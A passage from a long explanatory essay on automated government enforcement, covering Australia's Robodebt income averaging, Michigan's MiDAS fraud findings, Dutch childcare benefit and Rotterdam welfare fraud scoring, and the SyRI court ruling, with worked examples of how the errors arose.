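All of this assumes that the machine measures correctly, which speed cameras in Baltimore, Maryland, often failed to do. The *Baltimore Sun* reported in January 2014 that a consultant's audit had found that more than 10% of the cameras' 2012 tickets were wrong. City officials had claimed an error rate below 0.25%. The newspaper had already found a speeding ticket for a car that the camera's video showed stopped at a red light, although the tickets were supposed to pass human review.

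Errors on that scale weaken the benefits found in Říčany, where drivers apparently learned that speeding leads to a ticket. A driver who gets a ticket while stationary learns instead that tickets have little to do with speed.

### When do people accept a machine's decision?

Fresno's residents may have objected to the machine or to being caught. The experiment can't fully separate the two because the inspectors caught so few people. The one clue pointing to the machine is that households warned under automated enforcement were about 50% more likely to call the utility than households warned by an inspector. But some of these callers were asking about the pilot itself, and why a lottery had given their neighbour a higher threshold.

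Browne and colleagues report the utility's count of calls by topic. In well over a third of the complaint calls, callers asked staff to review a notice, a meter reading or the time of a violation. In another 176, callers disputed a notice because they had been filling, draining or using a pool, pond or spa, which the meter couldn't distinguish from watering a lawn. Other callers wanted help with their sprinkler timers. Some council members worried about "Big Brother", but many residents simply wanted someone to look at their case.

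Experiments on robot judges suggest something similar. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2021) asked Americans to rate the fairness of legal proceedings about bail, a criminal sentence or a consumer dispute. The descriptions varied in whether a human or an AI made the decision, whether the person affected got a hearing, and whether the decision was easy to interpret. People rated human judges as fairer, but a hearing raised the ratings even when the judge was a machine. An AI judge that offered a hearing or a clear decision could be rated about as fair as a human judge who did not.

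Chen and colleagues also found that people's preference for human judges seemed to depend more on beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness than on whether the judge could understand the person's point of view. If that is right, people might come to accept machines that prove more accurate, and an error rate like Baltimore's would do lasting damage to their trust. But the participants were judging imaginary cases and had nothing to lose, so a Fresno homeowner facing a real $50 fine may be harder to satisfy.

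Baseball kept its umpires and uses a machine to settle challenges to their calls. For a traffic or water fine, a machine would make the first decision and a person would hear the challenge. Fresno had a version of this, a telephone line that the researchers hired staff to answer. Even so, two weeks after the first notices, the backlog of calls was so large that the city suspended penalties.

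## What happened when programs raised debts and fraud penalties on their own?

Fresno residents who thought a notice was wrong had a number to call, although the line could not handle all the calls. When Australia's Department of Human Services began sending automated letters about possible welfare debts in 2016, it left out the phone number of its compliance team. The royal commission that later investigated the scheme said the omission was deliberate, in an overview reprinted by the law blog barnoldlaw (2023) in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*. The department wanted people to reply online because the savings it had promised depended on keeping them away from its staff.

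Australians call the scheme Robodebt. Services Australia, the department's successor, says the scheme ran under various names from early 2015 to late 2019. Michigan had introduced a comparable program for unemployment benefits, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), in 2013. Both could issue a demand for money based on a mismatch in the records without an official looking at the case.

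### From a tax record to a debt

Australians on income support, such as unemployment benefit, declare their earnings each fortnight, because the payment falls as earnings rise. Employers tell the tax office what they paid each worker over the financial year. Since 2004 the department had compared those totals with the earnings people had declared.

Glenn (2017) examined the process in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*, a report for the Commonwealth Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about federal agencies. The comparison produced about 300,000 discrepancies a year. The department ranked them by risk, and its staff investigated only the 20,000 or so that ranked highest.

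A compliance officer contacted the person and, if an overpayment seemed likely, sent a legal notice demanding payslips or other proof. If that didn't settle the matter, the officer used the department's legal powers to get payroll records from the employer, then entered the pay for each fortnight into a program that calculated any debt. Officers could spread an annual income figure evenly over the period only "if every possible means of obtaining the actual income information has been attempted".

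Robodebt turned this last resort into the usual outcome. The online version began with about 1,000 cases in July 2016 and went into full operation that September. It worked like this:

1. A program compared the tax office's figure with the person's declared earnings and picked out discrepancies.
2. It sent a letter to the person's account on myGov, a government website, or to the last address on file. The letter gave the person 21 days to go online and "confirm" their income.
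3. If the person hadn't gone online within 14 days, the program sent a reminder.
4. A person who logged in saw the tax office's figure and could accept it, correct it or enter more detail. The program checked any changes against preset tolerances and passed entries it could not accept to a compliance officer.
5. If the person never logged in, accepted the figure or left some fortnights blank, the program filled the gaps by income averaging. It spread the total evenly over the period in which, according to the employer, the person had worked there, and treated the result as the person's actual earnings in each fortnight.
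6. The program recalculated the benefit from these earnings. If the person had received more than the new amount, it issued a debt notice, often with a 10% "recovery fee" on top.
7. The department deducted the debt from current benefits or required former recipients to arrange repayment. If they didn't respond, it brought in debt collectors, and it could also take their tax refunds.

In an ordinary case, no official read the file, spoke to the person, wrote to the employer or did the calculation. The department expected to handle about 783,000 cases in 2016–17, nearly forty times the previous annual number. Once fully running, the system sent 20,000 letters a week, as many as the number of investigations the department used to do in a year.

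The discrepancies in the additional cases were also weaker evidence of a debt. Staff had been choosing those most likely to reveal an overpayment, and the program went back to 2010–11 and worked through the rest. The royal commission thought the files already reviewed had probably yielded most of the money. Yet automation removed the inquiries that could have shown whether these weaker cases were debts or innocent mismatches.

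In a 2015 pilot, only 40% of people got in touch after the first letter, and half of those accepted the tax office's figure. The department could therefore expect about four people in five never to supply anything better than an annual total. The full system came close to that proportion. By 27 January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those subject to the online process.

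### How averaging creates a false debt

Averaging can produce a debt for someone who declared all their income. Suppose a person earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefit, truthfully declaring zero income each time. Her employer tells the tax office that it paid her A$26,000 and gives the whole financial year as her period of employment.

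Spread over 26 fortnights, A$26,000 comes to A$1,000 a fortnight. Assume, purely for illustration, that benefit falls by 60 cents for each dollar of earnings above A$150 a fortnight. (The real income tests differed between payments.) The program would then calculate

overpayment per fortnight = 0.60 × (A$1,000 − A$150) = A$510

and, over the 13 fortnights on benefit,

debt = 13 × A$510 = A$6,630.

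| | Each fortnight in work | Each fortnight on benefit | Whole year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 | A$26,000 |
| Earnings after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 | A$26,000 |
| True overpayment | None, as she claimed no benefit | A$0 | A$0 |
| Overpayment the program finds | None, as she claimed no benefit | A$510 | A$6,630 |

A 10% fee would bring the bill to A$7,293.

The annual total in this example is correct. The debt appears because averaging moves earnings from the fortnights when she worked, and received no benefit, into the fortnights when she was out of work and did receive it. If her employer had given the exact dates of the job, the program would have put A$2,000 into each of the 13 working fortnights and found no debt. But employers didn't have to give the tax office dates more precise than the financial year.

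Exact dates would not have protected people whose pay varied within a job, such as a casual worker who claimed benefit only in fortnights without shifts. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, by an expert who reported to the royal commission, points out that students were also vulnerable because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. A student who finishes a course in November and then works until June has very different incomes in the two halves of the tax year.

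Averaging can also hide a real debt. Under the same illustrative taper, a man could be on benefit all year, earn nothing one fortnight and A$300 the next, and declare none of it. He would be overpaid by A$90 in each of the 13 fortnights he earned money, or A$1,170 in all. But his average would be A$150 a fortnight, the amount he may earn without losing benefit, so the program would calculate no debt. Glenn reported that averaging had favoured some people and overstated the debts of others. The department told him that it had not modelled how often either happened.

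One of the complainants in his report, "Ms H", was in much the same position as the woman in the first example. She left a job in November 2010, moved and claimed unemployment benefit. The tax data listed her as working for that business for all of 2010–11, so the program averaged her pay across the year. In 2016, after she didn't respond to the first letter, she received a bill for A$5,874.53, which also covered a second employer and the following year.

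She sent in bank statements and an employment contract, but a compliance officer decided that she had worked there all year. Staff then asked for payslips from a business that had changed hands several times. The department already had a note from December 2010 in which the employer confirmed the date she left. In January 2017 a manual reassessment reduced her debt to zero.

Other debts in the report fell from A$2,203 to A$332, from A$2,914 to A$610 and from A$3,777 to nothing after reassessment. These reductions show that the department could get better figures. Glenn chose the cases from complaints, so they can't show how large the typical error was.

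### Why averaging broke the law

The Social Security Act 1991 bases a person's entitlement on what they earned in each fortnight. It is meant to support people when they have little or no income, even if they earned a good wage six months earlier. A debt exists only if someone received more than the Act allowed them at the time. Average income can't show that unless the person earned the same amount every fortnight.

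The Solicitor-General, one of the government's senior lawyers, advised in September 2019 that averaged tax data alone could not establish a debt. The department would also need evidence that the person had earned a consistent income over exactly the periods the employer had reported. The Federal Court made a similar declaration when one of the lawsuits ended.

A departmental lawyer had earlier defended averaging as a last resort when people had been given a chance to provide information and hadn't done so. An agency does need some way to act when people refuse to cooperate, but the advice cited no statute or case, and Robodebt didn't use averaging as a last resort. The department could still have demanded payroll records from employers, but had chosen to stop doing so. If those records no longer existed, it could have accepted that it had no proof of a debt.

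The recovery fee had a separate legal problem. The Act allowed it when a person's refusal or failure to provide information had led to a debt and the person had no reasonable excuse. The program added it automatically when someone didn't respond, even if they might never have seen the letter. The royal commission found no evidence that anyone had considered the legal grounds for doing this. It also noted that the letters told people they needed to respond but didn't invoke any of the legal powers that would have obliged them to. Someone who ignored such a letter could still receive both a debt and a penalty.

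### Proving a debt wrong

Robodebt reversed the burden of proof. The process began with an inference that the recipient had under-reported income. The department invited the recipient to rebut it and demanded repayment if they failed to do so. This account comes from *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the National Anti-Corruption Commission's report on the conduct of six people involved in the scheme, which found that two had acted corruptly.

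The burden was especially heavy because people had to reconstruct their earnings from five or more years before, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed, and others had lost their records or wouldn't help. Some people had to contact a former partner who had been violent to get their payslips. Recipients now had to obtain these records themselves, although only the department had the legal power to demand them.

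Many people also didn't realise what they had to prove. "Mr S", a casual security guard, told Glenn that he had claimed benefit only when he wasn't working. The website showed him his annual earnings, which were right, so he confirmed them. It didn't make clear that the program would spread the figure across his whole period of employment, and confirming it led to a debt of A$3,777. He no longer had his payslips, and his employer had gone out of business. The debt fell to zero after he asked for a reassessment and gave more detail about his income.

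Glenn accepted that the department could reasonably ask people to explain a discrepancy. About 20% of those it contacted turned out to owe nothing after giving an explanation, roughly the same share as under the manual process. Glenn objected to critics calling this an error rate, and he was right. But the figure isn't reassuring either, because it counts only people who successfully explained themselves. It leaves out anyone who received a false debt because they never saw the letter, misunderstood it or couldn't find the evidence.

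He also concluded that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available" to the department at the time. The royal commission concluded that the results were frequently inaccurate. The two findings differ mainly over what counts as available information. If it means only what was already in the online system, the program's arithmetic was correct. But in the ordinary sense, available information also includes notes in the department's own files and payroll records that an official could get by writing to an employer. The commission's standard is better, because under the law the debt depends on what the person earned, whatever data the program had.

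### A rigid program, and the people who set its rules

The royal commission described the automation as a set of business rules with "no ability to move outside of specific and defined action" (quoted in iTnews, *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*). Once staff coded the rules, the system kept applying them until someone changed them.

An official who keeps seeing payslips that contradict the average may begin to doubt the method, but a rule engine like Robodebt will repeat the calculation unless its designers have programmed it to stop. Robodebt's designers could, for example, have written a rule that sent a case to an officer whenever someone had claimed benefit for only part of the year, or one that never raised a debt from an average alone. Both rules are simple to code, though they would have undone most of the savings.

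From July 2015, before the online system existed, staff applied the averaging rule by hand to about 100,000 cases. They no longer asked employers for records, and they averaged the tax office's figure if a person didn't reply or gave an incomplete answer. But people who did respond spoke to a compliance officer, who could listen to an explanation and tell them what information mattered. The online system applied the same rule to far more people and removed most of those conversations.

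Much of the work then returned as enquiries. So many people struggled with the website that the department had to bring in large numbers of temporary and agency staff to answer them. The government had expected the wider package to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt. The commission found that it would never have achieved the promised savings, partly because of this extra work and partly because officials had overestimated the number and size of the debts.

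### What the debts did to people

The commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It said the scheme made many people feel like criminals and traumatised them over money they might not owe.

Glenn also investigated a complaint from "Ms C", who had studied, worked several casual jobs and received benefits in 2013. She agreed that the annual totals on the website were correct and got a debt of A$4,386. She asked for a reassessment and later sent payslips, but a collection agency still demanded immediate payment, and she agreed to pay A$500 and then A$80 a week. In January 2017 she wrote to a minister that she had missed shifts while on the phone to the department, had lost her job because of stress and was having suicidal thoughts. Less than two weeks later, a manual reassessment cut the debt to A$508.

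The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agency staff not start or continue collecting a debt while someone disputes it, unless the law expressly allows them to.

By January 2017 newspapers had reported on families who received debt notices at Christmas, young people in despair and a young man's suicide. The scheme continued for almost three more years. Even people who disproved their debts lost time and sleep, and the commission had no doubt that others paid money they didn't owe because they couldn't face having to disprove the debt.

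The government eventually refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion. These amounts show how widely the department used averaging, but not how many people owed nothing, because the government cancelled every debt based even partly on averaging, including an unknown number that were at least partly real. The commission doubted that many of these were large enough to justify disrupting people's lives years later, and some may have cost more to collect than they were worth.

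### How silence became fraud in Michigan

Robodebt accused most people of having received too much money. MiDAS went further and accused them of fraud, which involves deliberate deception.

Besides handling fraud, the program collected unemployment taxes from employers and paid benefits for Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency, according to Open Minds' *Audit Of Michigan Integrated Data Automated System* (2017), a summary of a state audit. It replaced a 30-year-old mainframe computer in October 2013, and its aims included better customer service and more accurate data.

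When the information about a claim conflicted, for instance because a worker and an employer had reported different earnings, the program sent the worker a questionnaire about the discrepancy. Such a mismatch has many innocent explanations, such as a worker misreading a form or an employer entering the wrong date. The questionnaire was the worker's chance to explain the mismatch before the agency reached a decision.

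Many people never saw the program's messages. According to the Michigan AFL-CIO, a union federation, in its account of the audit, *Auditor General Hits Snyder on Screw-Ups in UI “Robofraud” & Veterans Home*, the program sent them to obscure online mailboxes, often six months or more after the person had returned to work. By then most people would have had little reason to check a mailbox for unemployment claims. If they didn't reply, the program entered a finding of fraud and added a penalty of 400% plus 12% interest. Most people learned of the accusation only when the state seized their tax refund or took money from their wages.

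The unions represent workers and are not neutral, but other reports match their description. Government Technology also reported garnished wages, seized tax refunds, and charges of tens of thousands of dollars for many of the accused. Michigan's penalties were the highest in the United States. A 400% penalty on a supposed overpayment of $2,000 adds $8,000, for a total debt of $10,000 before interest. Robodebt's 10% fee on the same amount would have been $200.

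The program treated silence as guilt and imposed the state's harshest penalty with no evidence beyond the original mismatch. A penalty that heavy might make sense for a proven fraudster, but a missed message doesn't show what a person intended, or even that they read the question.

People could appeal to an administrative law judge, and the backlog of appeals passed 26,000 in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). In cases that did not involve fraud, judges sided with the agency only 21% of the time. That figure covers only disputes that reached a judge, and the agency's weaker decisions probably made up a large share of them. One critic told the station that people had taken time off work and lawyers had travelled to fraud hearings, only for the case to be dismissed when they got there.

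### What the 93% error rate covers

The best-known number about MiDAS is an error rate of 93%, which is easy to mistake for the share of all its fraud findings that were wrong. It comes from a review that the agency carried out with the US Department of Labor and published in December 2016. The figures appear in a union newspaper, in Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017):

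| Fraud cases from October 2013 to August 2015 | Number |
|---|---|
| Cases the system flagged as fraud | 53,633 |
| Cases reviewed by the end of 2016 | 22,427 |
| Reviewed cases that were not fraud | 20,965 |
| Cases not yet reviewed | 31,206 |

The 93% error rate (20,965 of 22,427 reviewed cases) applies to cases where the computer system had made the determination, according to the Associated Press (2017). It does not describe the remaining 31,206 cases, let alone all the claims that MiDAS processed.

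The cases reviewed later had a much lower error rate. In May 2017 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency was working through about 28,000 more fraud cases from 2013 to 2015. It had reversed 47.5% of those reviewed so far that year and confirmed the rest (*Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, 2017). If the same rate had held for all 31,206 outstanding cases, about two thirds of the 53,633 findings would have been wrong. This estimate is rough because it relies on an unfinished review by the agency that had made the accusations, but it is still an appalling error rate for a system that imposed fraud penalties.

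A reversal also means only that the case was not fraud. Some of these people may still have been overpaid through an honest mistake, and they might have owed a repayment but not the 400% penalty.

The disputed fraud findings date from 2013 to 2015. In autumn 2015 the agency said that employees would start to double-check the system's findings, as FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reported. The agency then kept using MiDAS, with people verifying fraud cases.

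### Faults in common

The two systems failed at several points, and an agency that fixed only one of these failures would have left people exposed to the others.

| Fault | Robodebt | MiDAS |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Treated average income as actual income | Treated silence as fraud |
| Data | Imprecise employment dates, duplicated employers, lost declarations | Suspected errors in records from the old mainframe |
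| Notice to the person | Old addresses, unread accounts, no explanation of averaging | Unread online messages, poor explanation of the accusation |
| Removal of staff | No inquiry before most debts | No human check before automated fraud findings |

Both programs had trouble with data. Robodebt sometimes deleted income that people had declared, and it counted some earnings twice when an employer's name appeared in two versions. In Michigan, judges' decisions and internal records raised suspicions about information the agency had transferred from its old computer, but officials would neither confirm nor deny a problem. Cleaner data would have prevented some false accusations, but not those caused by averaging, which creates the A$6,630 debt in the example from a correct annual total.

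Poor notice was a more serious weakness because both systems depended heavily on people replying. Australia sent one woman's letters to her parents' address, where she had not lived for years, and she was abroad at the time. In early 2017 the department added a telephone number to its letters and began sending the first letter by registered mail. Changes like these give more people a chance to reply, but they would probably have helped more in Michigan, where failing to reply triggered the penalty, than in Australia, where people like Mr S replied and still had their income averaged.

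The two rules made different mistakes, but when information was missing, both programs decided against the person. The agencies could instead have referred these cases to an official or closed them. The drawback is that some people who really had been overpaid would then have escaped by ignoring their letters. But an agency can press people to reply without inventing a debt. Under Australia's old manual process, the agency could suspend payments to a current recipient who ignored a legal notice, without treating the silence as proof of how much they had earned.

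Removing staff allowed these faults to spread. An officer reading Ms H's file before the bill went out might have found the note about her last day at work. Staff might not have caught every such mistake, since an officer who looked at her case later got it wrong. But when the process relied on officers, it could handle only about 20,000 cases a year, which limited how many people a bad rule could hurt.

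Both agencies discovered many of their errors because the people they accused complained or appealed. People who owe more than the program charges them have no reason to do either. Years after the false accusations, auditors looked at 20 months of Michigan's fraud work and found that the agency had set penalties too low at least 49.4% of the time. Michigan Capitol Confidential reported that the agency had not programmed MiDAS correctly and may have missed the chance to charge another $840 million.

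## What happened when programs decided whom to suspect?

Robodebt and MiDAS accused people only after finding a discrepancy in the records. A risk-scoring model ranks people by how closely they resemble those whom investigators caught in the past, so it can make someone a suspect even when there is no discrepancy and they have done nothing unusual.

A high score from one of these programs leads to a letter, an interview or a visit from an inspector. What happens next, including any debt or penalty, depends on the law and on the officials who apply it. The best evidence comes from the Netherlands, where the tax authority, the national government and the cities of Rotterdam and Amsterdam all tried using programs to select benefit claimants for investigation.

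### How a fraud score is made

Rotterdam, the second-largest Dutch city, used a model from 2017 to 2021 to score the roughly 30,000 people on its welfare rolls. Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, in *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, describe it from the inside. They carried out the work for Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, and the city gave them the model file and the code. The process went like this:

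1. The city took the records of people it had already investigated and labelled each one "yes fraud" or "no fraud".
2. It attached 315 facts about each person, known as inputs. They ranged from age, sex and neighbourhood to command of Dutch and caseworkers' comments on the person's appearance.
3. A training program looked for combinations of inputs that separated the two labels. It built 500 decision trees, each of which sorts people by up to nine questions (such as whether the person is a woman), with every new tree correcting errors left by the earlier ones.
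4. The finished model gave every recipient a score between 0 and 1.
5. Officials ranked the recipients by score and investigated those at the top, about 1,000 people in an average year.

Some of these people only had to send in documents such as bank statements. Inspectors visited others at home, where they reportedly went through the laundry and counted toothbrushes.

Dutch law requires people on welfare to report changes in their finances or living situation, and Rotterdam said it wanted to find unreported changes quickly. A recipient who forgot to mention a new flatmate could therefore end up with the same "fraud" label as one who hid a job.

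Agencies have a reasonable argument for scoring. They can't check everyone, and every check burdens someone who is probably honest. Amsterdam visited every welfare applicant at home until 2007. If a model picks people more accurately, an agency can find the same number of breaches with fewer visits. Rotterdam added that early discovery also helps recipients, because an overpayment grows until somebody notices it. These benefits depend on the scores finding more breaches than other selection methods would.

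### How old checks create new suspects

The labels are a weak point, because an agency only knows about the breaches it has looked for. In a hypothetical city, two districts, North and South, each have 10,000 people on welfare, 5% of whom are breaking the rules. For years, inspectors have checked people in North four times as often as people in South, choosing at random within each district.

| | North | South |
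|---|---|---|
| People on welfare | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| People breaking the rules | 500 | 500 |
| People checked | 2,000 | 500 |
| Breaches found | 100 | 25 |
| Breaches found per person on welfare | 1% | 0.25% |
| Breaches found per check | 5% | 5% |

Suppose the agency trains a model on all 20,000 people and treats everyone without a proven breach as honest. Living in North appears to quadruple the risk. If the agency uses its next 2,500 checks on the people with the highest scores, all of the checks go to North. Inspectors find another 125 breaches there and none in South, so North's record is now nine times as bad as South's. The results seem to confirm the model, and the next version will rely on the district even more.

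Training only on people whom inspectors checked would remove this error, since 5% of checks find something in both districts. But that works only if inspectors chose people the same way in both places. If they had followed neighbours' tips in North, perhaps 10% of the checks there would have found something, and North would look twice as risky as South.

Rotterdam trained its model only on people it had investigated. It had chosen some at random, some because of anonymous tips, and some through themed investigations, which might cover, for example, all the young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. According to Braun and colleagues, about half the people in the training data had broken a rule, compared with 21% in a random sample of the city's welfare recipients.

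The data also included only 52 people under 27, when a representative set would have had about 880. Yet age was by far the most important input, and being young raised a person's score. The model's scores for the youngest recipients were therefore based on very few cases.

### The Dutch childcare benefits case

The Dutch state pays part of the cost of childcare, from a third for high earners to 96% for the poorest families. It pays in advance and calculates the exact entitlement later, which makes mistakes likely and the system vulnerable to abuse. One gang brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses, collected benefits in their names and sent them home with some cash.

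The Dutch tax authority, which administers childcare benefit, came under political pressure to fight fraud from 2011 and began using a risk-scoring model in 2013. The country's data protection regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, investigated the model and published its findings in 2020 in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*.

The model used dozens of indicators to score new applications and changes to existing ones from 0 to 1. The authority trained it on examples of correct and incorrect applications. Each month the 100 highest-scoring applications went to staff, who checked them by hand but could not see why they had scored so high. In the meantime, the authority could withhold the payment and ask the parent for documents.

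One indicator raised an applicant's score if they were not Dutch, although the director of the benefits department told the regulator that this alone could not produce a high score. The regulator confirmed that the authority used the indicator from at least March 2016 until October 2018, and the authority said it had used it since 2013.

Foreigners can claim the benefit only if they live in the country lawfully, so citizenship is somewhat related to entitlement. But the model used citizenship as an indicator and had none for lawful residence. The regulator concluded that the authority could have used less intrusive data, and that its use of citizenship was unlawful and discriminatory. The authority had already dropped the citizenship indicator by then, but only because retraining had shown that it no longer helped to predict errors.

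The model classified Dutch citizens with a second nationality simply as Dutch, although press accounts of the scandal often focus on dual nationality. An Associated Press story in the Columbia Basin Herald (2020), for example, reported that the tax office had targeted people because they held two nationalities. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens did find that the tax office had unlawfully kept data on Dutch citizens' other nationalities.

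Officials working outside the model used nationality more directly. In July 2013 the benefits department ordered monthly counts of applications by nationality, to look for sudden rises. Staff later deleted the results, so the regulator could not tell how long this went on. In two fraud investigations, officials requested data on every applicant with a particular nationality.

#### How a small error became a large debt

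Harsh rules determined what happened to parents after they were selected. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), which draws on a parliamentary inquiry, explains that a missing signature on a childcare contract, or a late or incomplete payment of the parents' share of the costs, was enough for the authority to reclaim everything a family had received.

Suppose a poor family has childcare costs of €15,000. The state pays 96%, or €14,400, and the parents owe the remaining €600. If they pay €100 too little, a proportionate rule would reclaim a small amount, but under the all-or-nothing rule they must repay all €14,400. A high-earning family that made the same mistake would have to repay about €5,000, because it had received less.

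Officials who checked the selected applications could also label a parent a fraudster, however minor the error. If such a parent had to repay more than €3,000, the authority automatically added a finding of "deliberate intent or gross negligence", which took away the right to repay in instalments. Officials used this threshold to process thousands of payment-plan requests faster. The Dutch authority inferred intent from the size of a debt, much as MiDAS inferred fraud from a missed message, though neither fact shows what a person meant to do.

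Parents who asked which document was missing often got no answer, so they had to disprove an accusation that nobody had explained. The authority also had a financial reason to keep pursuing them, because it had to recover enough money to pay for its new fraud detection methods.

#### The model, the law and the officials

Nearly 35,000 parents were wrongly accused of fraud over six years, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw. The scandal brought down the Dutch government in 2021.

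The model probably selected only a minority of these parents. At 100 applications a month, it would have picked about 7,200 in six years. The comparison is rough because the authority did not document the model's training before March 2016 and may have selected more applications in some periods. Parents also came under suspicion through their childcare agencies. An anti-fraud team investigated whole agencies after receiving signals such as inconsistent timesheets from childminders, and officials then pulled up data on the parents who used those agencies.

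The repayment rules harmed parents more than the model's selection did. A parent chosen at random with the same unsigned contract would have lost just as much money. If the rules had been proportionate, a parent whom the model selected unfairly would have faced a delayed payment and a request for papers. That would still have been discrimination, but it would seldom have ruined anyone.

Amnesty International describes the model as a small though important part of the scandal, alongside harsh rules, rigid interpretations of the law and officials who ignored warnings. Zajko goes further and argues from Dutch cases that people often blame AI for harms that come from a much older suspicion of the poor. This fits the childcare case, since officials also singled out nationalities by hand. Still, the model itself exposed foreign parents to these rules more often than Dutch parents, and staff could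 not easily notice this because they could not see why it selected someone.

### Why a court stopped SyRI

The Dutch national government had meanwhile built a broader system for finding suspects. SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*) let welfare bodies, the tax authority, the police and municipalities combine their files on the same people. In *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment*, Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) use the legislation and its history to reconstruct how the system worked.

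The agencies in a project first agreed on a set of risk indicators with the welfare ministry. They sent their data to a foundation called the Information Bureau, which replaced names with codes, compared the data with the indicators and restored the names of those who looked suspicious. The ministry then analysed these cases further and sent risk notifications to the agencies.

The government published a few example indicators. One was a couple who lived together but had registered at separate addresses, which would entitle them to more benefit. Another was a bank balance that rose sharply within a year. These examples resemble written rules more than the patterns a trained model finds, but the government kept the real indicators secret, along with the algorithm and the ministry's method of analysis. It refused to disclose them even to Parliament.

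AlgorithmWatch's *High-Risk Citizens* quotes the ministry's explanation that lawbreakers who knew the indicators would know which stored data to concentrate on. This is a real concern, because Říčany's police got better results by hiding their threshold for speeding tickets, and a fraudster who knew about the bank balance indicator could keep the money elsewhere.

Six organisations, including a large trade union federation, sued the state. In February 2020 the district court in The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

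The state accepted that SyRI interfered with private life, so the court had to decide whether the interference was justified. The judges agreed that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that it made sense to use new technology for it. But they found that the law did not strike the required fair balance between that aim and the intrusion.

Secrecy was central to this conclusion. The legislation allowed agencies to combine 17 broad categories of data, but did not specify which facts could justify treating someone as a risk. The judges could not see the model, so they could not verify that the intrusion was necessary or proportionate. The legislation also did not require anyone to tell people that their data had gone through the system or that a risk report about them existed, so they could hardly correct a mistake.

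The court was also concerned about discrimination, since agencies had used SyRI only in poor neighbourhoods. The program might have linked low income or an immigrant background with fraud. The claimants did not have to prove that this had happened, because the state had to show that its safeguards were good enough, and it couldn't do so while withholding the details. Under Robodebt, by contrast, the burden of proof had been on recipients.

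An agency can hide its indicators from the public and still show them to a judge or an independent auditor in confidence, so the ministry's concern about fraudsters doesn't justify withholding them from the court. The Dutch state gave the court no more than it had already published.

Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius caution that the ruling was limited to the circumstances of the case. The court did not prohibit fraud scoring, and left open whether SyRI counted as automated decision-making under EU data protection law. (Zuiderveen Borgesius is on the editorial board of a journal published by one of the claimants.)

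### Inside Rotterdam's model

The judges in the SyRI case never saw its model, but outsiders were able to examine one from Rotterdam. Braun and colleagues asked governments across Europe for their models, and of the dozens of cities they contacted, only Rotterdam handed one over. The city refused to release the training data on privacy grounds, but it had accidentally embedded real records, without names, in a file of charts.

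The journalists treated the top tenth of scores as high risk and ran two kinds of test. The first compared how often different groups landed in that tenth. The second isolated the effect of a single trait. To test for sex, for example, they made two copies of the data, set everyone to male in one and female in the other, and scored both, so any difference in the scores had to come from that input.

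| Who was more likely to be flagged | Compared with | How much more likely | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with poor Dutch | People with good Dutch | 2.2 times | Traits altered |
| Women | Men | 1.25 times | Traits altered |
| People struggling financially | People not struggling | More than 2 times | Simple comparison |
| Migrant mothers | Single Dutch men | More than 5 times | Several traits altered |

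Both tests are useful because they can give different answers. Parents were overrepresented in the high-risk group by a factor of 1.7. When the journalists changed only the number of children, from none to one, the effect was much smaller. Most of the overrepresentation came from other facts that tend to be true of parents, such as having been in a relationship.

These tests show whom the model flagged but not whether the flags were correct. The city withheld the "yes fraud" and "no fraud" labels, so the journalists could not check whether, say, young recipients broke the rules more often. Some invented combinations of traits may also be rare in real life, though tests on artificial data gave mostly similar results.

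In its own evaluation, the city found that the model was 50% better than random selection at finding breaches, the most favourable figure for any of these deployed systems. If 21% of random checks found a breach and the improvement carried over to ordinary recipients, about 32% of the model's checks would have found one. The city could then have found the same number of breaches with a third fewer checks, but more than two thirds of the people it investigated would still have done nothing wrong.

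Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the model's performance curve for the journalists, called it "essentially random guessing". That seems too harsh if the 50% figure is right, but random selection is also an easy standard to beat. It matters more how the model compares with a short list of sensible written rules or an experienced caseworker. A model that uses 315 facts about people's private lives should do clearly better than either.

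Rotterdam had written code to test the model for bias but confirmed to the journalists that it did not use the code. According to a WIRED and Lighthouse Reports article republished by the Pulitzer Center, the city changed the model's inputs four times and stopped using the model in 2021, after outside auditors found that people could not tell whether it had flagged them and that some inputs risked biased results. The city later accepted the journalists' overall findings.

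There is less public evidence on national systems. France's social security agency, CNAF, also scores recipients. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, CNAF told journalists that it had never audited its model for bias. Campaigners have taken the agency to court, alleging discrimination against people with low incomes or disabilities. Fortune's *Denmark's renowned safety net turns into a political battleground* (2024) reported that Amnesty International had warned that year that Danish fraud-detection algorithms put welfare recipients at risk of excessive surveillance and discrimination. Without the kind of access Rotterdam gave, outsiders can't easily tell how large such effects are.

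### Amsterdam tries to build a fair model

Officials in Amsterdam knew about these failures and set out to avoid them. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to select new welfare applications for investigation. More than half of the city's investigations found nothing wrong, and officials wanted to investigate fewer honest people. They expected the model to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 residents out of debt collection.

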